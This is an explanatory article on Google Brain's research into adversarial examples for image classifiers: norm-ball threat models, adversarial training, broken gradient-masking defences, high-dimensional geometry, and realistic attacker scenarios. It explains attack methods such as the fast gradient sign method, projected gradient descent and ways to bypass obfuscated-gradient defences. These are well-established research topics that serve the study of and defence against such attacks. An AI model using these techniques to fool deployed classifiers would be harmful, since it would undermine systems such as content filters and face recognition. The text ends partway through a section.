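# Google Brain's later research on adversarial examples and realistic threat models

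## Adversarial examples and the questions Google Brain raised in 2018

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The usual illustration is a photograph whose pixels have been altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model gives it a different label. Between January 2018 and January 2019, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups, published four papers that questioned how they and others in the field had been studying such inputs. The researchers asked whether errors under tiny alterations are a separate phenomenon or a consequence of ordinary inaccuracy, and whether a defence against tiny alterations makes any real system safer.

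### How a small change flips an answer

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns a label such as "panda". A learning algorithm, not a programmer, produces an approximate rule for connecting the two from example images paired with correct labels, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. Google's Inception system learned from millions of these labeled images. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label little weight. After training, researchers report the test error, the share of new images from the same source that the model gets wrong.

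Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, held the network fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. The classifier AlexNet labelled one batch of photographs correctly, but after they were altered it labelled every one "ostrich". Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while far fainter designed changes reduced its accuracy to zero. The altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to design them, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks.

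A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In their best-known example, described in HdM Stuttgart's *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers*, a classifier labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence and an altered copy a gibbon with 99.3%. Each pixel value was altered by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, ten values shift the total by 0.01, and the 3,072 values of a colour image 32 pixels square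 shift it by about 3.

Neural networks are not linear, but their designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, so Goodfellow and his co-authors expected the same method to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. With ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy for people to read, it raised the error rate of one digit classifier from about 1% to 89.4%. The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation but did not prove it, and the Brain papers reopened the question.

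The meaning of "adversarial example" drifted in these years. Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant an image with an imperceptible change. He later preferred the wider definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. His *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written summary of a keynote lecture at a security workshop that year, gives the example of an apple he photographed in a mesh bag because the odd setting might fool a vision model. The picture was unaltered, but it counts under the wider definition. Much of the literature kept to the narrow sense.

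### The attacker's problem

To compare defences, researchers need a measure of how much an attacker has changed an image. Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an attacker changes these values to 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of differences (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The l_0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the field calls it one.) The l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.4. A second attacker who brightens all four pixels of the original by 0.1 makes a larger change by the l_0 norm but a smaller one by the other two.

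| Perturbation | l_0 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given input. An l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1 around the original image contains the second attacker's picture but not the first attacker's.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, wrote out the problem that most defence papers of the period shared. The attacker receives a random test image x with correct label y and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within the ball:

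maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and p specifies the norm. The usual score is the share of test images the model gets wrong after the attacker adds the best perturbation found. Researchers call this quantity "adversarial robustness", although as written it is an error rate; many papers report its complement, accuracy under attack.

The score depends on how well the attacker searched, so a weak search makes the defence look stronger than it is. It is an average over randomly drawn images and does not guarantee the result for any particular image. It also excludes changes outside the ball. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks but is usually a large change in any of these norms, so the score does not account for it.

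It also presupposes a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Some attackers are content with any error, while others need a particular one. In Goodfellow's example, a person trying to get past face recognition at a secure building must be mistaken for someone with access. A white-box attacker knows the model in full, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Usage of "black-box" varies, and Goodfellow asked authors to state exactly how much access they give the attacker. Even an attacker with very little access can train a substitute model, design images that fool it, and expect some of them to fool the target too.

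The order of moves matters as much. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and usually wins. Most of the literature assumed that the defender publishes a model first and the attacker adapts to it. Goodfellow called this the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

### Adversarial training and the defences that failed

Adversarial training was the most durable defence and the most direct. The model learns from images perturbed to fool it, each paired with its correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave clean images and attacked copies equal weight in training, and continually regenerated the copies against the current state of the model. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Models trained with random noise of the same size instead still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits. But adversarial training protected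 the model only against the single-step attack used in training, and attacks that used more computation still fooled it.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method a more rigorous basis by stating its goal as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find the model parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase the loss and moves the image back into the ball if a step leaves it. They restarted this search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggested, but could not prove, that there were no much worse perturbations nearby. Their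 best models kept 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

Other proposals fared worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year and whose designers claimed white-box security. Seven appeared strong because they deprived the attacker of a usable gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to cause an error, but they did not remove the model's errors.

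The attackers found a way around each trick. Some defences cleaned up the image with an operation that has no gradient before passing it to the classifier. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attackers computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one in part, within the limits each defence's designers had set. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it withstood the attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

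Gilmer and colleagues combined these results with two earlier papers by Carlini and Wagner, one of which broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and counted 18 defences that had proved weaker than their designers reported. Part of the trouble is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does, an asymmetry that Athalye and his co-authors pointed out.

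The other part is computational. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case without the running time exploding as networks grow. Each unit in such a network either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a checker that tries every combination for n units faces up to 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of these, and proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. These networks were about ten times the size that earlier tools could handle, but still very small next to an image classifier. Gilmer and colleagues inferred that measuring robustness in a norm ball exactly, which amounts to finding the nearest error, is NP-hard in general, and they expected evaluation to stay difficult. Particular networks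 may still be easy to check, but the general hardness explains why most papers relied on attacks that might miss errors.

### A problem chosen because it was easy to score

Researchers first used the norm ball for convenience. Goodfellow explained in his lecture that they wanted to test classifiers on arbitrary pictures, but paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Instead, they started from an image with a known label, changed it so little that the label must still hold, and copied the label across. On this account, they kept the perturbation small to preserve the label, not to hide the attack, so researchers should make ε as large as they can while the copied labels remain correct.

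This also determines which norm to use. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits with one another, and one digit with a noisy copy of itself. In l_2 distance, the noisy copy was 4.8 from its original, while the closest pair of different digits was only 2.83 apart, so an l_2 ball large enough to include the noisy copy could also include a different digit. In l_∞ distance, the noisy copy was 0.3 from its original, closer than any two different digits, which were at least 0.76 apart. He acknowledged that other examples would favour other norms.

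Goodfellow called the norm ball the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories, and said that it was not a current, applied security problem. He had hoped that some simple idea would solve this toy version and then also work on inputs that are hard to label. By mid-2018 he judged the outcome disappointing. The best defences trained directly on the norm-ball measure and did not work outside the ball. The digit model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood months of public attack under l_∞, failed when attackers used a different norm.

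Some of this is hindsight. The 2014 paper did describe copying labels from nearby points, but it justified a small ε by the limited precision of image sensors and files. Many researchers who adopted the norm ball also treated it as a description of a real attacker. Mądry and colleagues, for example, introduced their work by citing autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection.

### The papers and their authors

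Gilmer, Metz and colleagues published the first of the four papers, *Adversarial Spheres*, in January 2018. For an artificial dataset, they proved how the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error. They later revised and retitled the paper. In July, Gilmer, Ryan Adams of Princeton, Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl reviewed the defence literature in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), followed in September and proposed an open contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous picture. Its co-authors included Goodfellow and Paul Christiano of OpenAI. In January 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), used random noise to extend the argument from artificial data to real photographs. Google merged Brain with its other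 AI laboratory in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind (2023).

"Agenda" is a label here for overlapping work. No joint programme document is known, and no one co-wrote all four papers. Gilmer and Goodfellow each co-wrote three, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote two. In a subsection of the July paper, Goodfellow also sets out a different view from his co-authors on how much the volume of a model's errors matters for security.

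Google Brain's researchers asked why these errors exist. Neural networks might have a peculiar defect close to each image, or any model that makes mistakes at all in a space with thousands of dimensions might have one nearby. Theorists are still working on this question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is one example. The researchers also asked whom a defence protects against, since a real attacker may have no reason to keep changes to an image small.

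## Theory and controlled experiments on why small perturbations cause errors

Without a formula for the probability distribution of photographs, researchers cannot calculate how far a typical photograph should lie from a classifier's nearest error. Google Brain's researchers began with an artificial task for which they could do this calculation, and later looked for the same pattern in real images.

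### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to identify which of two spheres with the same centre a point lies on. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie at distance 1 from the centre and half at distance 1.3, in random directions. The task can be solved exactly by computing a point's distance from the centre and checking whether it is above or below, say, 1.15.

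A network with two hidden layers learned the task from 50 million points and made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent from random points on the inner sphere. After each step they moved the point back onto the sphere, so its correct label could not change. The search showed that a typical point on the inner sphere was close to an error, even though random sampling had found none. The mean distance from the starting point to the error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

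This result counted against a popular explanation at the time, that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, meaning outside the set of inputs that the data source can produce. Every point on the sphere is a possible input. High dimension seemed to matter. The search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

A simpler model shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have errors everywhere. The "quadratic network" squares the values of its hidden units and adds them up. After a rotation of the axes, it assigns a point z to the outer sphere when

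α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network makes no errors if and only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. Even a single coefficient above 1 causes errors, because the inner-sphere points on that coefficient's axis score above 1. Similarly, a coefficient below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

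With 50 million training points, the network learned 500 correct coefficients. With 1 million, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong according to the paper's main text (a figure caption says 394). A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. The researchers estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. An attacker moves the point towards the faulty axes, where the effects no longer cancel. Even when the network started with perfect coefficients, the researchers could find errors after 1,000 steps of further training. The usual loss rewards higher confidence on average points, so it can fall while the worst case gets worse.

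### Why a small error set lies close to everything

The paper's theorem holds for any model on this task, whatever its design. Let p be the model's accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. Since 99% of values fall below 2.33 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

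The proof uses a known result in geometry to find the error set of a given size that stays as far as possible from all other points. This set is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the sphere. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is nearly always close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap with 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. Almost all points lie near the equator, so they are about 0.10 from an error, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

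Higher accuracy raises the limit very little. Making errors 100,000 times less frequent, at one in 10 million, only slightly more than doubles the distance the formula allows, to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, from the small quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to it. On this task, the errors were about as far from correctly classified points as the total error rate allowed, so the networks had no special defect near each point. The only way to increase that distance was to make fewer errors. Adversarial errors also did not form a distinct class that a detector could recognise, since most errors lie close to some correctly classified point.

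The researchers identified the theorem's main limit. They built an artificial error set for the handwritten digits of MNIST by finding the direction in which the digits vary most and marking the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The average l_2 distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits. Since an error set of similar size can be about five times farther away, no theorem that covers all models can explain why the real network's errors are so close. A sphere is the same in every direction, but digits vary widely in a few directions and hardly at all in most, which makes it possible for errors to be far from most digits.

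Adversarial training had already achieved some of that possible improvement. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 1.4% of clean digits, twice as many as the ordinary network, but its nearest errors were at an estimated distance of 5.0. The true distance is probably somewhat smaller, because attacks can miss closer errors. Still, robustness and test error both rose, which could not happen to networks already at the limit on the spheres.

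### From spheres to noisy photographs

Ford and colleagues applied the same mathematics to photographs. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so they used the distribution of noisy copies of a single photograph, which is known. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The researchers asked how close to the original photograph they should expect to find an error, given μ, the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong.

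For a linear model the answer is exact. The boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane, at some distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy is an error when this part exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve value falls below t standard deviations. Solving for d gives

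d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a linear model misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times farther. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The gap between random and designed perturbations therefore comes from the number of dimensions, and it occurs even when the decision boundary is flat.

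Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for them. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then ran an attack to find the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. In an example from ImageNet, a model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

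For clean images, this pattern has been observed but not proved, since a thin region of errors could extend close to an image and almost never show up in noise. For the noisy copies, a proof similar to the argument about caps shows that, for any model, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five models were already near that limit, so moving errors farther from noisy images would require fewer errors in noise. To keep errors more than 5.0 away at σ = 0.6, a model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Training on noise did not come close to this rate. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 model trained on noisy images scored 99.9% on those images and 77.5% on new noisy images.

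### What training against perturbations does to other errors

If errors on noisy images and errors under attack have a common cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images randomly degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but both also greatly reduced accuracy on some types of corruption.

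| CIFAR-10 model | Average accuracy, all corruptions | Most severe contrast change | Most severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Training on noise (σ = 0.1) | 81.2% | 19.4% | 38.0% |

Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explained the pattern in terms of spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Both kinds of training make a model less sensitive to fine, pixel-scale detail, where noise is concentrated, but more sensitive to smooth changes across the whole picture, such as fog and loss of contrast.

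The researchers also tested several published ImageNet defences that attackers had since broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the image. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the designers would have had a warning if they had run this test. It takes little compute because it needs only random samples, not a search for the nearest error.

MNIST is the exception. The adversarially trained digit model of Mądry and colleagues resists small l_∞ perturbations, but its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary model, and 27.5% with random black specks, against 81.4%. The model appears to have learned to treat each pixel as black or white, which removes small changes and makes its boundary far from flat. A noise test would have wrongly rejected this defence, even though it works against the perturbations it was designed to resist. Ford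 and colleagues concluded that a defence can overfit one norm, and recommended that researchers report accuracy on a range of corruptions as well as accuracy under attack.

### How much geometry explains

Robust classifiers for the spheres do exist. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, built one by linking any two points less than about 1.49 apart. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and one from each 1.64. The inner points therefore form a single cluster, while the outer points stay isolated. The classifier assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it joins the cluster, and moving the point by up to 0.0375 almost never changes the result. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only models that make a noticeable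 share of errors. Since the geometry of the spheres allows a robust classifier, the standard networks failed on this task because they did not learn one.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives a general method, with the spheres as one example. The method divides the space into small random cells and gives each cell the label that an accurate classifier assigns to most of the data in it. The robustness guarantee requires the gap between classes to exceed the size of the attack by a factor that grows with the dimension, so in high dimensions it covers only very small attacks.

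In many high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies very close to every large enough set, a property called concentration of measure (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026). The more the data concentrate, the lower the maximum robustness of any model that errs at a given rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated this maximum from samples of real images in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), and in most settings they found a large gap between it and the robustness of the best robustly trained models. Prescott and colleagues obtained more accurate estimates in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), these estimates strengthened the conclusion, and concentration accounts for only a small part of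 the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. These measurements extend what Gilmer and colleagues had found with their artificial MNIST set, and they are the best evidence against applying the sphere theorem to photographs. They do not affect the noise result, which concerns a distribution that does concentrate.

### Features, invariance and the data manifold

The noise paper also did not explain why models err in noise at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that image collections contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot interpret and a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they perturbed each image until a classifier assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked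 wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images alone learned to classify ordinary pictures. Because the labels matched nothing else in the images, the network must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore carried real information about the classes.

Gilmer and Hendrycks (2019) responded in *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'* that researchers need a broader definition of robustness. They noted that a model can classify images using only the high-frequency component, which contains the finest detail. Ilyas and colleagues saw this as another example of useful patterns that people cannot interpret, and agreed that models should withstand a much broader set of perturbations. They also accepted that errors in noise can be a sign of non-robust features. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that relies on fragile patterns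 will fail when noise obscures them, and a model that fails in noise can be expected to make errors on images very close to the original.

Later work has narrowed the features account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are errors caused by a blind spot in one model's weights, not by any feature of the data.

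Another objection concerns the drawbacks of robustness in a norm ball. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, including Carlini and Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain, studied changes that alter the correct label but not the model's output. Their first example was a classifier for the spheres that ignores 10 of the 500 dimensions and is almost always right. An attacker can move any inner point onto the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary attacks on inner points fail, so a test that uses only those attacks would miss the fault.

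The team then altered 100 MNIST digits to resemble a different digit and asked 40 people to label the results. When the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average, people chose a new label in 55% of cases. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, the usual l_∞ limit for MNIST, they chose a new label in 21%. Researchers who assume that every image within that limit keeps its original label are therefore sometimes wrong. On the few-pixel images that people relabeled, an ordinary network agreed with them 54% of the time, while a network trained to resist few-pixel attacks agreed only 38% of the time. The claim that robust training makes networks more likely to miss such changes depends on this few-pixel comparison, because the ordinary network was also wrong on every relabeled l_∞ image.

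Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, revisited the role of the data manifold. They objected that people cannot solve the spheres task in high dimensions, so it has no equivalent of an imperceptible change. They instead trained a model to sort images of curves into those that cross themselves and those that do not. A program generated each curve and its label, so the researchers could check the true label after any change to the curve. After 66 million training images, the model was 98.75% accurate. Pixel perturbations that are very hard to see cut this to 12.86%. When the attacker could only alter the curve itself, and so stayed on the manifold, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

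The model's ordinary test errors were mostly hard cases, such as barely visible crossings, while the pixel attacks worked on both easy and hard curves. This is evidence against ordinary test error as the source of adversarial examples. There was more support for a link to noise, since the model kept 92.84% accuracy under the same pixel attack after training on noisy images. This benefit was much larger than Ford and colleagues had seen on photographs, but it shrank at higher resolution. Kindermans and Staats expected that models trained on a collection like ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples even with more and cleaner data.

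Recent theory treats geometry as one cause among several. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates the sphere theorem as a warning about high dimensions but judges that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Real images do not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. Zhao also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find it efficiently.

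## The 2018 review of defence papers and their attack scenarios

Defending a model against small perturbations improves security only if some attacker would use them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers that proposed such defences and gave security as the reason. They compared the papers' assumptions with situations where somebody has a motive to fool a model. They left out work with other aims, such as better accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also exempted some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had developed separately and was often based on realistic attackers.

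A review like this can show that papers give no motive for the attack they study, or give a motive that does not fit the attack. It cannot rule out that some attacker will need an imperceptible change, because its search can miss examples and new systems create new opportunities. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a realistic case might emerge, and described their own scenarios as sketches, not full analyses of a threat.

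### What an attacker can submit

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal (any error or a particular one), knowledge (from white-box to black-box) and action space, and by the order in which attacker and defender act. The action space is the set of inputs the attacker is able or allowed to submit. It depends on whether the attacker chooses the starting input and on what the final input must still look like or do.

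| Action space | Starting point | Requirement for the submitted input | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The original content is still there | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
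| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past software that looks for copyrighted video. The match must stay watchable, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with heavy cropping or footage filmed off a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. Someone who posts intimate pictures of a person to harass them has a similar problem, since the victim must remain recognisable but the picture can otherwise change.

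In the voice-assistant case, a voicemail or television advertisement sounds innocent but makes a device unlock a door or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues admitted that this case needs extra assumptions, namely that someone who would otherwise become suspicious is listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud.

Spammers and malware authors have more freedom, because they can build each input from scratch. A spam image only has to deliver its advertisement, and a malicious program only has to work. A thief who steals a phone that unlocks by face recognition can show the camera anything, and attackers have already beaten the iPhone X's system.

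Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that fits the indistinguishable perturbation scenario, in which the attacker must start from a given input and change it undetectably. They found none. Subtle changes often help because they make an attack easier to deny and slower to detect, but an attacker who cannot make them can usually make a larger change or start from another input.

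The order of play also affects what counts as a working defence. Carlini and Wagner had broken several methods for detecting adversarial examples by designing new attacks against them. This shows that the detectors fail when the defender moves first, but they might still be useful against attackers who do not adapt. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have prevented some of these cycles of publishing and refuting defences. In spam filtering the two sides play repeatedly, so a filter that stops this month's attack is useful even if it fails later.

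### The standard rules and the stop sign

Well over fifty of the papers used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only within a norm ball. Many papers did not state their rules, so Gilmer's team inferred them from the tests and informal descriptions. The team knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

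The indistinguishable perturbation is the closest match in the taxonomy, but a poor one. Images at the same l_2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. A larger ε therefore allows obvious changes while still excluding some subtle ones. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the review, likens the research to searching for lost keys only under the streetlight. Gilmer and colleagues objected to the security claims but saw other good reasons to study small perturbations, so the post goes too far when it takes the review to mean that most of this research is not useful.

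The most common motivating example was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a particular junction is not limited to tiny changes, and the best-known altered signs in the literature carried visible stickers. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any viewing angle, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the particular model in the car.

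Cars also have to cope with signs blown down by the wind, junctions where a sign is missing, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. No detector is perfect, so designers must make the car safe even when it misses a sign. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises fewer unaltered signs is not clearly an improvement.

The argument is about relative effort, so it does not rule out a saboteur who wants an alteration to go unnoticed for months. But even researchers who defend norm-ball work doubt the scenario. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

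The other scenarios also fit the standard rules poorly. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, so they have no reason to make small changes to a randomly chosen sample. At a checkpoint with a human guard, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines needs a licence plate that human reviewers cannot read either, so glare-producing spray or fake mud is a better choice. If a cheque is altered to fool only the machine that reads the amount, the bank will reverse the transaction once a teller looks at it, so ordinary forgery is more attractive.

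### A leading defence under different rules

Gilmer and colleagues examined how the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its l_∞ limit of 0.3, would fare under different rules. They imagined an attacker trying to get prohibited pictures past a filter. The attacker's changes need not be subtle, but they must preserve the content, so a handwritten digit must stay clearly readable.

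They defined the foreground as every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel, and let the attacker change only the rest. The digits remained easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, using no information about the model's weights, design or training data. It found an error after a median of 6 queries.

A better norm-ball defence would not solve this problem. The background changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. A model that gave every image in such a ball the same label would misclassify some of them.

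Gilmer and colleagues said themselves that the result was not a surprise, because the model's designers had trained it only for small l_∞ changes. Carlini and colleagues later set out the rule that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be important but does not count as breaking the defence. On that view, the demonstration does not refute any claim by Mądry and colleagues. It is evidence that a designer can learn very little about a content filter from success under the standard rules.

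### The test set attack

In a test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the test error is e, this takes 1/e attempts on average, so a defence that raises test error from 1% to 2% cuts the average from 100 attempts to 50. Gilmer and colleagues listed 11 papers whose defences raised test error, and concluded that these defences leave a model more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one.

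The attack takes no expertise, as users showed when they used everyday objects to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs. Goodfellow pointed out in his lecture that an attacker who finds one error can send the same input every time, so a model that is right on 99% of fresh inputs may be wrong on everything this attacker submits.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, in general, researchers should assume a rise in test error makes a system less secure. They reasoned that a classifier should only become easier to attack if its errors occupy a larger volume of the attacker's action space. They also cited the theorem about spheres, in which a model can keep its errors farther away only by making fewer of them, but acknowledged that nobody had shown such a tight limit for image datasets.

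### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even share

Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection under his own name. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them, and transfer them between models. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which computes one altered copy of each image. Together these copies occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs, so random sampling would never hit one. Yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker can compute them directly.

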